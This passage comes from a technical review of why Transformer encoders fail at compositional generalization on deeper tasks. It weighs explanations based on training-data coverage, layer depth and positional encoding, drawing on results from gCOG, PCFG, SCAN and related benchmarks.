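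The theorem also shows only that a good network exists, and Redhardt and colleagues list whether training finds it as an open question. In earlier work, Schug and colleagues (2023) tried a hyperteacher and found that two standard methods without built-in modules failed on unseen combinations, while networks with a modular design succeeded. Even the modular networks got worse when they were much larger than the task required. These learners had a harder job than the later students, because they had to infer each task from a limited number of examples, while the later students mostly received a description and had unlimited data. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that training reaches compositional solutions only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity, and otherwise reaches what they call fractured ones. So bigger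 may not be better for every network or task.

### Which training tasks are enough

Scaling doesn't help if the training tasks don't determine the answer, for example when a module never appears in training. Redhardt and colleagues use the term "compositional support" for the requirement that every module appear in at least one training task.

A less obvious requirement is connected support, which means that the modules can't be split into two groups that never appear together in a training task. In an example from Schug and colleagues, each task uses two of six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Every module appears, but a student that fits all the training tasks perfectly can still fail on tasks that combine modules 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 fixes this.

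Suppose the last matrix, Ω, treats two of the hidden units alike, and we swap those two units in modules 4, 5 and 6 but not in modules 1, 2 and 3. The output of every training task stays the same, because the swap only exchanges two interchangeable units. But in a task that combines modules 1 and 6, the matrices no longer line up, so the sum changes. Two different hyperteachers can therefore produce the same training data but different test outputs. The student can't learn from the training data which one to match, however large it is and however many examples it sees.

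Very few tasks are needed to meet both requirements. With 16 modules and three per task, eight well-chosen triples out of 560 are enough, but in practice the students needed more than that. Redhardt and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the training tasks and found that R² fell when they left out one module or split the modules into two separate groups, as the theory predicts. It also fell noticeably when a few modules appeared in only one training task each, even though both requirements still held. They attribute this to such rare modules being easy to memorize. Having a few modules appear much more often than the rest did no harm.

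These results come from particular ways of choosing tasks, and there are an enormous number of others. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* raises this as a general problem for the field, because nobody can test every way of dividing combinations into training and test sets.

### More examples or more combinations

Nobody knows the full list of modules in real data, so it's hard to say whether collecting more data adds new combinations or just more examples of the old ones.

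Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two for image models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They took two properties of an image, such as shape and color, each with n possible values, which gives n × n combinations. The training set included k combinations for each value, and the model had to identify both properties in images of the remaining combinations. They chose the best version of each model by its score on the test itself, which favors the models and makes their failures more convincing.

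To test the effect of data quantity, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with n = 3 and k = 1, and increased the number of images fourfold, up to 120,000 on some datasets. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

This test is harsher than necessary, though. With k = 1, each shape appears in only one color, so a model can name the shape from its color and never make a mistake in training. In Redhardt and colleagues' terms, the support is disconnected, and no amount of data could have helped. Uselis and colleagues give better evidence in the appendix, where they used photographs of real objects with n = 3 and k = 2. Each shape then appears in two colors and the combinations form a connected chain, but more images still didn't help.

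More combinations did help. When the models trained on less than about 10% of the combinations, they scored at chance on the rest. Between 25% and 75%, they reached 60 to 80% accuracy, and above 75% they passed 90% on most datasets. Uselis and colleagues also tried vision Transformers, which are encoder Transformers that take patches of an image as tokens. Both kinds of model depended on the share of combinations in training, as their accuracy on unseen combinations shows:

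| Dataset | Combinations in training | Images | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Colored digits | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Abstract shapes | 92% | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

The Transformer scored lower with twice as many images of abstract shapes. The study tested Transformers with four to eight layers and widths of 384 and 512, and none beat ResNet-50 overall. It doesn't report how accuracy changed with size, so it provides little evidence about model scale.

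It is surprising that the networks needed 75% of the combinations, because in principle far fewer would do. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a model represents a red square as the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square", then two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right. With ten shapes and ten colors, that is 20 combinations out of 100. These combinations give 20 sums, which are enough to work out the 20 color and shape vectors once the vectors are centered around zero. But the networks developed this additive structure only after training on most of the grid. As with the hyperteacher, training doesn't necessarily find an efficient solution even when one exists.

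Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in image generation. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* they trained diffusion Transformers from scratch to draw four shapes in eight colors, and varied how many of the 32 combinations the images covered while keeping the total number of images fixed. Covering more combinations raised accuracy, even though each one then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. In a follow-up with up to eight shapes and 16 colors, accuracy on unseen combinations depended on how many colors each shape had appeared in. It was near 40% with two colors per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Six colors out of 16 is well below 75%, so there doesn't seem to be a universal threshold.

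Adding new tasks to the training data doesn't always help more than adding demonstrations of the same tasks. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), a robot policy trained on 16 of 64 possible tasks, chosen so that every pair of instruction elements appeared at least once. It succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% for a policy trained on all 64. When demonstrations were limited, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, because each task got more demonstrations. So it seems best to cover every pair and then use the remaining demonstrations for more examples of the same tasks.

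Larger models show signs of the same effect. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a language model scored 33.33 on a test of office automation after training on 1,000 example runs in environments that combined several others, compared with 12.83 after training on 1,000 runs in single environments. The combined environments were also more complex, so variety may not be the only reason for the higher score.

### Whether this applies to deeper tasks

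These findings would explain the gCOG result if they covered productivity, but the tests almost entirely measure systematicity. Redhardt and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same family, with up to K components in both. When they raised K, they trained a new network on a new family. Every image in the study by Uselis and colleagues combines exactly two properties. None of these studies trained a network on three components and tested it on four.

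Schug and colleagues tested something like this in 2023 with their modular networks. Accuracy on unseen tasks fell when the tasks had more components than any in training, even though the networks had identified the modules correctly. Giving the networks more steps to work out each task helped a little. The setup was older and smaller, but this is the only direct test here, and it counts against the view that coverage of the modules is enough.

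Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw between two and seven circles and then tested them on zero, one, eight or nine. Accuracy averaged 52.5%, but varied so much between training runs that the average means little. A model with about 14 times as many parameters averaged 72.1%, again with a wide spread, and training on up to eight times as many images made no clear difference. This is only loosely a test of productivity, because drawing nine circles instead of seven makes a larger picture but doesn't require a longer chain of operations.

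The hyperteacher has the same limitation. An extra component adds one more matrix to a sum, and a network can compute all the terms of a sum at once. Redhardt and colleagues tested a deeper hyperteacher, with three hidden layers instead of one. It was noticeably harder, but more training tasks still helped. All its tasks had three hidden layers in both training and testing, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a family of fairly deep tasks but doesn't test whether it could handle tasks one layer deeper than those it trained on.

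Questions that need two lookups in a row are closer to what productivity requires. In "who is the mother of the author of this book?", the answer to the first lookup is the input to the second. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), Transformers that answered directly could handle new questions as long as each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-step questions. If a fact had never appeared as a second step, they couldn't use it there, even though they knew it from single-step questions. The gap between familiar and new questions mostly grew as the models got larger. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports that the training data needed for two-step tasks grows with the number of tokens n at a rate between n² and n^2.5. This rate depends mainly on the data and hardly on the model's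 size or design. Ten times as many tokens would then require 100 to about 300 times as much data.

If facts have to appear in training in the position where the test will use them, productivity is especially difficult, because two-step training examples have no third position. The gCOG networks had this problem because they never trained on nested conditionals. As with the two hyperteachers, the training data fit both the right rule and a wrong one, so there is no reason to expect a larger encoder to be better than a small one at learning the right rule.

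The coverage explanation gives a good reason why the encoders failed at depth 5, and it predicts that they would do much better if the training set included a varied sample of depth-5 trees. But testing them on other depth-5 trees would then measure systematicity. Testing productivity would still require deeper trees, such as those of depth 7, and the experiments with hyperteachers and images don't show that the networks would pass that test.

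## The view that deeper tasks need computation that extra parameters do not supply

The gCOG encoders may have lacked something they needed for deeper trees that training data alone can't provide, whereas the coverage explanation assumes that suitable examples would have been enough. Two separate arguments support this view. The structure-building argument, which Ito and colleagues make, is that a Transformer has no way to assemble a kind of structure that never occurred in its training. The sequential-steps argument is that deeper tasks need longer chains of computation, and a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of steps. Neither argument gives a reason to expect much from extra width or heads. Extra layers should help if the network is short of steps, but not if it lacks a way to build new structures.

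### Filling a structure and building one

In gCOG, a new combination at depth 3 puts different operators and objects into the same three slots, one for the condition and two for the branches, but a depth-5 tree has a shape that no training tree had. Ito and colleagues argue that generalizing to such a tree takes "another level of abstraction", because the network has to work out how structures fit together, and they know of no mechanism in modern Transformers that would make this possible.

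Saying that the networks failed because the structures were new comes close to restating the result, since productivity tests always use new structures. The argument becomes testable if it also covers new structures that are no larger than the training ones. Suppose an encoder learns to solve depth-5 trees with the inner conditional in the "then" branch, and the test puts it in the "else" branch. The test trees have the same depth, length and operators as the training trees, so the encoder should have enough layers for them. If it still fails, the new shape is the likely cause. Ito and colleagues did not make this comparison.

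Taken literally, the claim that Transformers have no mechanism for new structures is too strong. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) constructed a Transformer that can check strings of any length against a given pattern with a single set of weights, if it repeats a block of layers more times for longer strings. An ordinary Transformer with enough layers can do the same up to some maximum length. So suitable weights exist for at least some tasks whose inputs can keep getting longer. The gCOG results support a weaker claim about learning, that training on one shape of tree doesn't lead a network to a procedure for other shapes. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from the coverage explanation.

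### One layer for each level

The sequential-steps argument is easier to make precise. Take this expression, where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

(((true XOR true) OR true) XOR true) AND true

Suppose each layer can evaluate any operator whose inputs the network has already worked out. The layers then proceed as follows:

1. "true XOR true" is false, which leaves ((false OR true) XOR true) AND true.
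2. "false OR true" is true, which leaves (true XOR true) AND true.
3. "true XOR true" is false, which leaves false AND true.
4. "false AND true" is false, which is the answer.

The expression has four levels and takes four layers to evaluate. A two-layer network could evaluate only as far as "(true XOR true) AND true". Making it wider wouldn't help, because the outer operators can't be evaluated until the inner ones have been, however many calculations the network can do at once. If every Transformer worked like this, a network with L layers could handle expressions up to depth L and no deeper.

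Yuan and colleagues take roughly this position in their survey, writing that a question with k steps usually needs at least k layers. In their addition example, a carry may have to travel from the last digit to the first. If it moves one position per layer, a network with fewer layers than digits can't get the sum exactly right.

Some trained networks seem to work through a task one step at a time. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small direct models on made-up facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain two, three or four facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then took a model that had mastered four-step questions and trained simple classifiers to identify the intermediate people from its activations. The earlier people in the chain appeared in shallower layers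 and the later ones in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues report that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of steps, and they proved a matching lower bound. But the proof covers only the worst case, for networks whose attention doesn't depend on the query, as the video-question paper *AgentVidBench* (2026) notes.

### Merging steps in pairs

A network can process the outer operators before it has the inner result, because each operator and the value on its right together determine what happens to the value coming from the left. "XOR true" flips that value, "OR true" sets it to true, and "AND true" keeps it. The expression above then becomes "start with true, flip, set to true, flip, keep".

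The network can merge neighboring instructions before it has the value they apply to:

1. "Flip, set to true" has the same effect as "set to true", and "flip, keep" has the same effect as "flip".
2. "Set to true, flip" has the same effect as "set to false".

Merging gives the same answer, false, in two rounds instead of the four that evaluation took. Each round halves the number of instructions, so eight steps take three rounds and 1,024 steps take ten. The model also needs a layer or two to read the instructions and apply the result.

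This only saves layers because a merged instruction is no bigger than the ones that went into it. A network can do only four things to a single true-or-false value: keep it, flip it, set it to true or set it to false. On the toy board, an instruction is a list of nine destinations, one for each square, and it stays that long however many commands it combines. The same is true of the carries in Yuan and colleagues' example of binary addition, where each position creates a carry, stops one or passes it on. These correspond to "set to true", "set to false" and "keep". A network can therefore merge neighboring positions, so it doesn't need one layer per digit.

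Merging is less practical when there are many possible values. Yao and colleagues' larger dataset has 500 people. To merge "teacher of the instructor of" before identifying the person in the question, a model would need a table with an entry for every person the phrase could apply to, whereas a model that takes one step at a time only has to keep track of one person. This may be why their models did the lookups in order.

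Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that merging works for any finite-state machine. A Transformer can reproduce T steps of such a machine with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width that depends on the number of states but not on T.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact layer count for a harder task. The input lists k shuffles of N items, and before each one the network must also apply a hidden shuffle. The hidden shuffles are the same for every input but never appear in it, so the network has to store them in its weights. When k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough. The first layer combines each hidden shuffle with its partner in the input, and each later layer doubles the length of the chains worked out so far. With k = 16,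 five layers can therefore apply 32 shuffles in a row. In exchange, the construction needs a width of kN(3 + log₂ k), which is 560 for 16 shuffles of five items.

### How far a fixed number of layers can go

Merging raises the limit considerably but doesn't remove it. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, calculated the limit for a simple task. The network receives a list of links such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, in any order, followed by a starting number, and must follow the links for a fixed number of steps. They assumed that attention can only connect neighboring tokens or tokens that carry the same number, and that the network is wide enough to store everything it collects. Under these assumptions, a network with L attention layers can follow at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The higher figure is possible because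 a token can sometimes join three pieces of the chain instead of two.

| Layers | Steps at one level per layer | Steps with merging, any order of links | Steps with merging, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | 121 |
| 12 | 12 | 2,047 | 88,573 |

Tian and colleagues then trained three-layer networks and tested them on links that had not appeared in training. The networks solved three-step problems perfectly, but reached 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. On four-step problems, they got about 90% right when the links came in an order that the theory allows and about 20% otherwise. These networks had trained on problems with the same number of steps as the test, so unfamiliar depth can't explain the drop. They seem to have had too few layers, starting at the number of steps the theory predicted. Order mattered because each token could only use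 the tokens before it. Under the same rules, order shouldn't matter in an encoder, where each token can use the whole input.

The more general limits come from the theory of circuits. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize, such as all strings with an even number of 1s. A single layer can recognize that one by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of such machines. The toy board belongs to this class, because any chain of "rotate" and "shift" reduces to one of four rotations combined with one of nine slides, which gives 36 possible outcomes. But tracking arbitrary shuffles of five items is outside the class. No Transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can do it for sequences of every length, unless circuits of fixed depth are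 as powerful as circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists generally expect that they aren't, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal start from this result and a similar one about graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. They showed that Transformers can solve both problems if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input size. For any regular language, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for strings of n tokens. That makes 29 layers for 64 tokens, and four more each time the length doubles. For connectivity, 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The method is again merging. A path of up to eight steps exists if some midpoint can be reached in up to four steps and the destination can be reached from there in up to four more. To solve the same problems at a fixed depth,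 the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

To test how well this describes trained networks, they also trained Transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles of five items and recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. According to the curves they fitted to the best runs, a network with six layers and a width of 512 kept track of about 23 shuffles. Increasing the number of layers to 24 raised this to about 310, while doubling the width to 1,024 raised it only to about 30. Both changes add roughly the same number of parameters, so this is good evidence that some tasks need steps that extra parameters alone can't replace.

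*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a small decoder-only Transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence to a long enough input. Here "small" means that the product of the number of heads, width and numerical precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)) for an input of length n. With four layers the exponent is 1/65,536, so the bound doesn't rule out any practical network. The proof also requires each token to use only earlier tokens, so it doesn't apply to encoders, for which an equivalent proof would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

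### What a network can express and what training finds

These counts show what a network could do with the right weights, which training may never find. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 20,000 questions answered new two-step questions almost perfectly, but three-step questions took 200,000. On four-step questions, a model trained on a million examples got 6.3% right. The same kind of model, with the same number of layers, got 100% after two million, so the earlier failure wasn't due to a lack of layers. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of the chain, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps. The amount of training data needed seems to depend mainly on the number of combinations, as the coverage explanation would predict.

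Wang and colleagues proved something similar about their shuffles. Their task needs few layers, and a number of examples roughly proportional to kN contains enough information to solve it. But if training uses only chains of the full length k, a broad class of learning methods that models gradient descent needs either computing time or a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. This is because a partial solution does no better than chance on the full chain, so training gets no signal from partial progress. Mixing in shorter chains solves the problem. In their experiment, a standard encoder Transformer learned chains of four from 100,000 examples that mixed lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained only on chains of four.

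The gCOG training set also mixed easy and hard tasks, but the hardest was depth 3. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, each layer learns its operation from chains of one particular length. The layer that joins two chains of four into a chain of eight learns nothing useful until chains of eight appear in training. Their setup is simplified, but it shows why extra layers may not help with deeper tasks.

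Even networks that learn to merge may learn a method that fails on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with one to 16 layers to simulate 19 different machines on sequences of 100 symbols. The best run for every machine got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same length, with far fewer layers than steps. On longer sequences, accuracy fell sharply, while a recurrent network stayed perfect. When the task was to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even, the Transformers seemed to count the 1s and then look up the total, and they made mistakes on totals that were rare or absent in training. A single layer can do this task if it is wide enough, so the problem was again not a shortage of layers.

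### Counting layers for gCOG

The longest path to an answer in gCOG takes three operators at depth 5 and four at depth 7. Even at one operator per layer, a four-layer encoder would have just enough layers for depth 7 and one to spare at depth 5. A possible plan for depth 5 uses no merging at all:

1. Every question token finds its object on the grid and works out its own answer, all at the same time.
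2. The inner if-then-else collects the answer to its condition and the answers of its two branches, and keeps the right one.
3. The outer if-then-else does the same with its own condition and branches.

The final linear layer can then read off the answer. The same plan takes two layers for depth 3 and four for depth 7.

This plan doesn't include working out which questions belong to which conditional, and that may take another layer. Trained networks can also be less efficient than the best construction. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks needed 4.8 extra layers for each doubling of the sequence length, though four would have been enough in theory. So a shortage of layers could well explain why the largest encoder failed at depth 7. This explanation is less convincing at depth 5, where the plan uses only three of the four layers and leaves one for the extra work.

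The results for the smaller encoders don't fit this view either. If each layer let the encoder handle one more operator, two layers should be enough for depth 3, three for depth 5 and four for depth 7, and results at each depth should improve once the encoder has that many layers. They did improve at depth 3. This agrees with Chen and Zou (2024), who proved in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* that a simplified Transformer needs two attention layers to look up the answer to a question among question-answer pairs in its input, while one is enough to memorize sequences. But results didn't improve this way at depths 5 and 7, so too few layers can't be the whole explanation for the failures there.

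Training on some depth-5 trees and testing on others would help test this view as well as the coverage explanation. If the four-layer encoder succeeded, four layers would be enough for depth 5, and the original failure would have to come from what the encoder learned at depths 1 and 3. A failure would be harder to interpret because it could come from too few layers or too little training data. Yao and colleagues' models also failed on four-step questions until they had two million examples.

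## The view that positional encoding and training choices cause the failure

Size may have been the wrong thing to vary. A network with enough layers and suitable training data can still fail because of settings that look like technical details, such as how it represents positions or when its training stops. For example, a Transformer did badly on a benchmark's longer sequences in 2020, but similar models did much better a year later, after researchers had changed little besides settings like these.

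### How the PCFG scores rose

The benchmark is PCFG SET (PCFG for short), the string-editing task of Hupkes and colleagues. Given "append swap F G H , repeat I J", the model must write "H G F I J I J", because "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "repeat" writes a string twice and "append" joins the two results. The task has ten such functions, which can nest to any depth. The lengths and depths of the roughly 100,000 examples follow those of English sentences.

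Their Transformer had an encoder and a decoder with six layers each. It got 92% of ordinary test sequences right, 72% of those in the systematicity test and 50% of those in the productivity test. They trained it for at most 25 passes over the data, did not tune its settings, and warned against reading the scores as general claims about Transformers.

They were right to be careful. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, got much higher scores from the same kind of model:

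| Model | Productivity | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (2020) | 50% | 72% |
| Longer training, new embedding scaling | 65% | 87% |
| The same, with one layer repeated | 78% | 93% |
| The same, with relative positional encoding | 85% | 96% |

Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 passes through the training data instead of 25. Researchers often use early stopping, which ends training once the score on held-out in-distribution items stops improving. But on most compositional benchmarks, any reasonable model soon gets nearly all of those items right, while its accuracy on harder items is still rising. In COGS, for example, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the original paper reported 35% on the generalization test. Csordás and colleagues got 65% by running the original code without early stopping, and 81% after further changes.

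Csordás and colleagues credit the rise to 65% on PCFG's productivity test to longer training, but embedding scaling mattered too. A Transformer with absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so their relative size matters. The original design multiplies the token vectors by the square root of the model's width. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position vectors by that number and gave the token vectors a starting size that depends on the width rather than the vocabulary size. With the long training, the original scaling averaged only 47% on the productivity test and varied enormously between runs, while the new scaling averaged 65%. On in-distribution items, the original scaling scored 92% and the new one 96%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem.

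Repeating one layer lets the model reuse what it has learned. If "reverse" only comes first in the training examples, an ordinary Transformer may learn it only in its early layers. This makes ordinary Transformers sensitive to module coverage, which *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* examines.

Relative encoding helped for a different reason, which is easiest to see on SCAN, a benchmark where models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A decoder has to write an end marker when its answer is complete. If no training answer has more than 22 symbols, a decoder with absolute positions can learn that answers always end by position 22, which is wrong for every longer test item. A decoder with relative encoding can't easily learn this rule. When the training answers had up to 26 symbols, a model with a repeated layer got 21% of the longer answers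 right with absolute encoding and 100% with relative encoding.

However, relative encoding reached only 20% accuracy with the original limit of 22 symbols, where 80% of the test items contain combinations that never occur in training. The model seems to have solved the length problem but not the compositional one.

The reported PCFG gains are probably slightly inflated, because the benchmark has no separate validation set for its harder tests, and Csordás and colleagues tried several scaling schemes and reported the best one. Still, a gain of 35 points is too large to come from such choices alone. Productivity stayed behind systematicity at every step, and the final model still failed on 15% of the productivity items, compared with 4% of the systematicity items.

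### Which choices help with which test

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) compared design choices on twelve datasets. Their base model had only two encoder layers, two decoder layers and a width of 64. In one task, it trained on adding numbers of up to eight digits. With absolute positional encoding, it then got 0.5% of sums with nine or ten digits right. With a relative encoding that also linked output positions to input positions, it got 98.8% right.

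On PCFG the gain was smaller and mostly in productivity, which rose from 17% to 26%, while systematicity rose from 43% to 45%. In the version of the encoding that worked, the model learned a vector for each distance. When it learned only a single number per distance and added it to the attention score, both PCFG scores fell to 10% or below.

Letting the decoder copy symbols from the input raised both PCFG scores by about nine points, which makes sense for a task whose answers consist of input symbols. No change helped much when a word such as "jump" appeared only on its own in training and the model then had to use it in longer commands.

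Ontañón and colleagues also varied model size, using relative encoding and the copying decoder. The table gives the PCFG scores with separate weights for each layer, then with weights shared across layers.

| Layers | Width | Productivity | Systematicity | Productivity, shared weights | Systematicity, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 34% | 53% | 31% | 50% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% | 74% | 56% | 78% |
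| 2 | 128 | 54% | 76% | 51% | 64% |
| 6 | 128 | 53% | 75% | 63% | 83% |

Size can improve productivity, at least for very small models on this benchmark. Adding layers or doubling the width raised it by about 20 points, but doing both raised it no further unless the layers shared weights.

On simpler tasks, such as writing a string twice, the larger models sometimes did much worse. At width 64, accuracy on that task was 57% with four layers and 0% with six. Ontañón and colleagues later found that a lower learning rate prevented this collapse, so the extra layers had looked harmful because the original rate was too high.

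The most relevant result on encoders comes from COGS, which has two tests with deeper nesting than the training data, either of phrases ("the cake on the plate on the table") or of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that..."). Encoder-decoder models scored almost zero on both. Ontañón and colleagues then removed the decoder and had an encoder label each word, for example with the word it depends on. A fixed procedure turned the labels into the formula. With absolute encoding, the encoder got 14% of the deeper phrases and none of the deeper clauses right. With relative encoding, shared weights and a better way to pick out the related word, it got 68% and 23%.

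On some tasks, an encoder Transformer can therefore handle deeper nesting than its training examples had, though these tasks may be fairly easy. Each label depends largely on nearby words, so another level of nesting adds more labels to predict but doesn't require a longer chain of operations.

### Why unseen positions cause errors

The original positional encoding turns each position number into a list of sine and cosine values that change at different speeds. For example, a sine wave that advances by 0.01 radians per position climbs from about 0.01 to 0.39 over the first 40 positions. At position 400 its value is −0.76, so the layers of a model trained on inputs of at most 40 tokens have to work with a number outside their training range. Relative encodings have a similar weakness, because two tokens in a 40-token input are never more than 39 positions apart.

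Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, improved length generalization without using longer training inputs. For each training batch, they drew position numbers at random between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and assigned them to the tokens in order. The tokens of a five-token input might get positions 12, 340, 341, 1,107 and 1,980. Training therefore includes large position numbers and large distances from the start, and the model learns to rely on order because exact distances no longer carry information.

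In a test on Transformer encoders trained on up to 40 tokens and evaluated on 41 to 500, the best randomized positional encoding beat the best standard one by an average of 12.0 percentage points across 15 tasks. The largest gain was 43.5 points, from 56.5% to 100%, on a task that requires finding the symbol missing from the second copy of a string. Accuracy on reversing a string rose from 62.3% to 95.1%. These figures come from the best of 30 runs for each encoding, so a typical run would do worse.

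Tasks that require calculation improved much less. On an arithmetic task that needs a stack, the kind of memory used to track nested brackets, accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.9%, where chance is 20%. Multiplication did not improve. Randomized positions let the model apply what it has learned to longer inputs, but they don't help if it never learned a general procedure. Ruoss and colleagues say they corrected only one cause of failure.

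The method also requires choosing the largest position number in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw positions from a continuous range instead of a list of whole numbers and report better results on longer inputs.

No single encoding seems to be best. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained Transformers of three sizes with nine encodings each, and tested them on inputs up to eight times as long as the training inputs. Different tasks needed different encodings. Some models could look up one item in a longer input, but none of the 27 combinations of size and encoding succeeded at two lookups in a row.

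### Longer programs and larger states

Longer programs contain unfamiliar positions as well as extra operations. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) compared absolute encoding with rotary encoding, a relative method that many language models use. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position. The rotations of a query at position m and a key at position n therefore differ by (m − n)θ, where θ is a fixed angle, so position affects their comparison only through the distance between them.

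One of their tasks, GridShift, closely resembles the toy board. A program shifts rows and columns of a grid, and the model has to list where the marked cells end up. In the other task, Folding, the program folds a sheet of paper and punches holes through it, and the model has to list the cells with holes. In training, programs had one to four operations, and sheets and grids had sides of 4 or 6. The models had six layers and wrote their answers one token at a time. The table shows the share of answers that were completely right.

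| Test | Folding, absolute | Folding, rotary | GridShift, absolute | GridShift, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sizes and depths as in training | 97.0% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| 5 to 8 operations | 2.1% | 65.1% | 9.3% | 57.5% |
| Side of 8 | 17.1% | 19.1% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| Both | 0.4% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 22.4% |

ORION is an additional training signal that makes the network predict the correct sheet or grid after each operation. The results don't support the abstract's claim that ORION caused the gain on deeper programs. Without rotary encoding, it left accuracy on deeper Folding programs at 2.6%, and with rotary encoding, it added about two percentage points on each task.

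Gokul and Meher also widened the Folding model from 3.5 million to 26 million parameters. Accuracy on deeper programs rose from 1.1% to 2.9% with absolute encoding and from 41.9% to 54.6% with rotary encoding. Almost all of the gain with rotary encoding came by 11.2 million parameters. This is good evidence that the wrong encoding can hide the benefit of size.

But rotary encoding didn't remove the limit on depth. In a shorter training run on Folding, accuracy was 84% at five operations, 60% at six, 18% at seven and 9% at eight. The models had six layers, so the drop after six operations is consistent with a shortage of sequential steps. It could also be a coincidence, because Gokul and Meher varied the models' width but not their number of layers.

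None of the methods helped with larger sheets and grids, perhaps for the trivial reason that the input includes a token for the size and the models never trained on the token for 8. Still, the three difficulties respond to different remedies. Randomized positions helped with longer inputs but hardly with nested arithmetic, and rotary encoding allowed a few more operations but did nothing for larger states.

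### Why relative encoding did nothing on gCOG

Relative encoding didn't help with the deeper trees on gCOG, which suggests that positions weren't the main obstacle. Unfamiliar positions were hardly an issue there anyway. An instruction has one token for each operator and each if-then-else. Not counting the end marker, a depth-3 instruction has four tokens and a depth-5 instruction with one more conditional has seven. The grid adds 100 tokens to every input, so training with a relative encoding had already covered all the short distances.

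Too little training doesn't obviously explain the failure either. The long PCFG runs used about 20 million examples, counting repeats, and the original runs used about 2 million. The larger gCOG encoders trained on 12 million, which is between the two.

The range of depths in training is a more likely reason for the difference. PCFG sequences nest to many depths, and Gokul and Meher trained on every depth from one to four, so in both cases the training data included examples that apply one operation to the result of another. The gCOG networks were never trained on one conditional inside another. The SCAN results suggest that the range of training examples matters. With a repeated layer and relative encoding, accuracy on longer answers was 20% when training answers were capped at 22 symbols, 71% at 25 and 100% at 26, so the encoding became useful only when the training data covered enough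 of the combinations in the test.

The type of output could also explain part of the difference. PCFG models write a sequence, so they can stop too early, an error that relative encoding corrects. A gCOG encoder picks one of 138 labels, so it can't make that error. A decoder also gets more steps than an encoder, because it runs once per output symbol and can read what it has already written. But Ruoss and colleagues showed with their missing-symbol task that better positional encoding can also help an encoder that gives a single answer, so the type of output is unlikely to be the main reason.

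The kind of composition probably matters more. A PCFG function acts on the strings that follow it, and much of the task is copying the right symbol from the right place. Distance helps with this. In gCOG, the network has to work out which questions belong to which conditional. If the instruction lists one branch after the other, a conditional is farther from its "else" branch when the "then" branch contains another conditional. The same relation then appears at different distances, and a relative encoding doesn't represent a token's level in the tree.

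An encoding that does represent the nesting level can work very well. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a one-layer model that counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested part of an expression. It evaluates that part, replaces it with the result, and repeats the layer until no brackets are left. After training on expressions of depth 1 and 2, it got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30, on logic, arithmetic and list operations.

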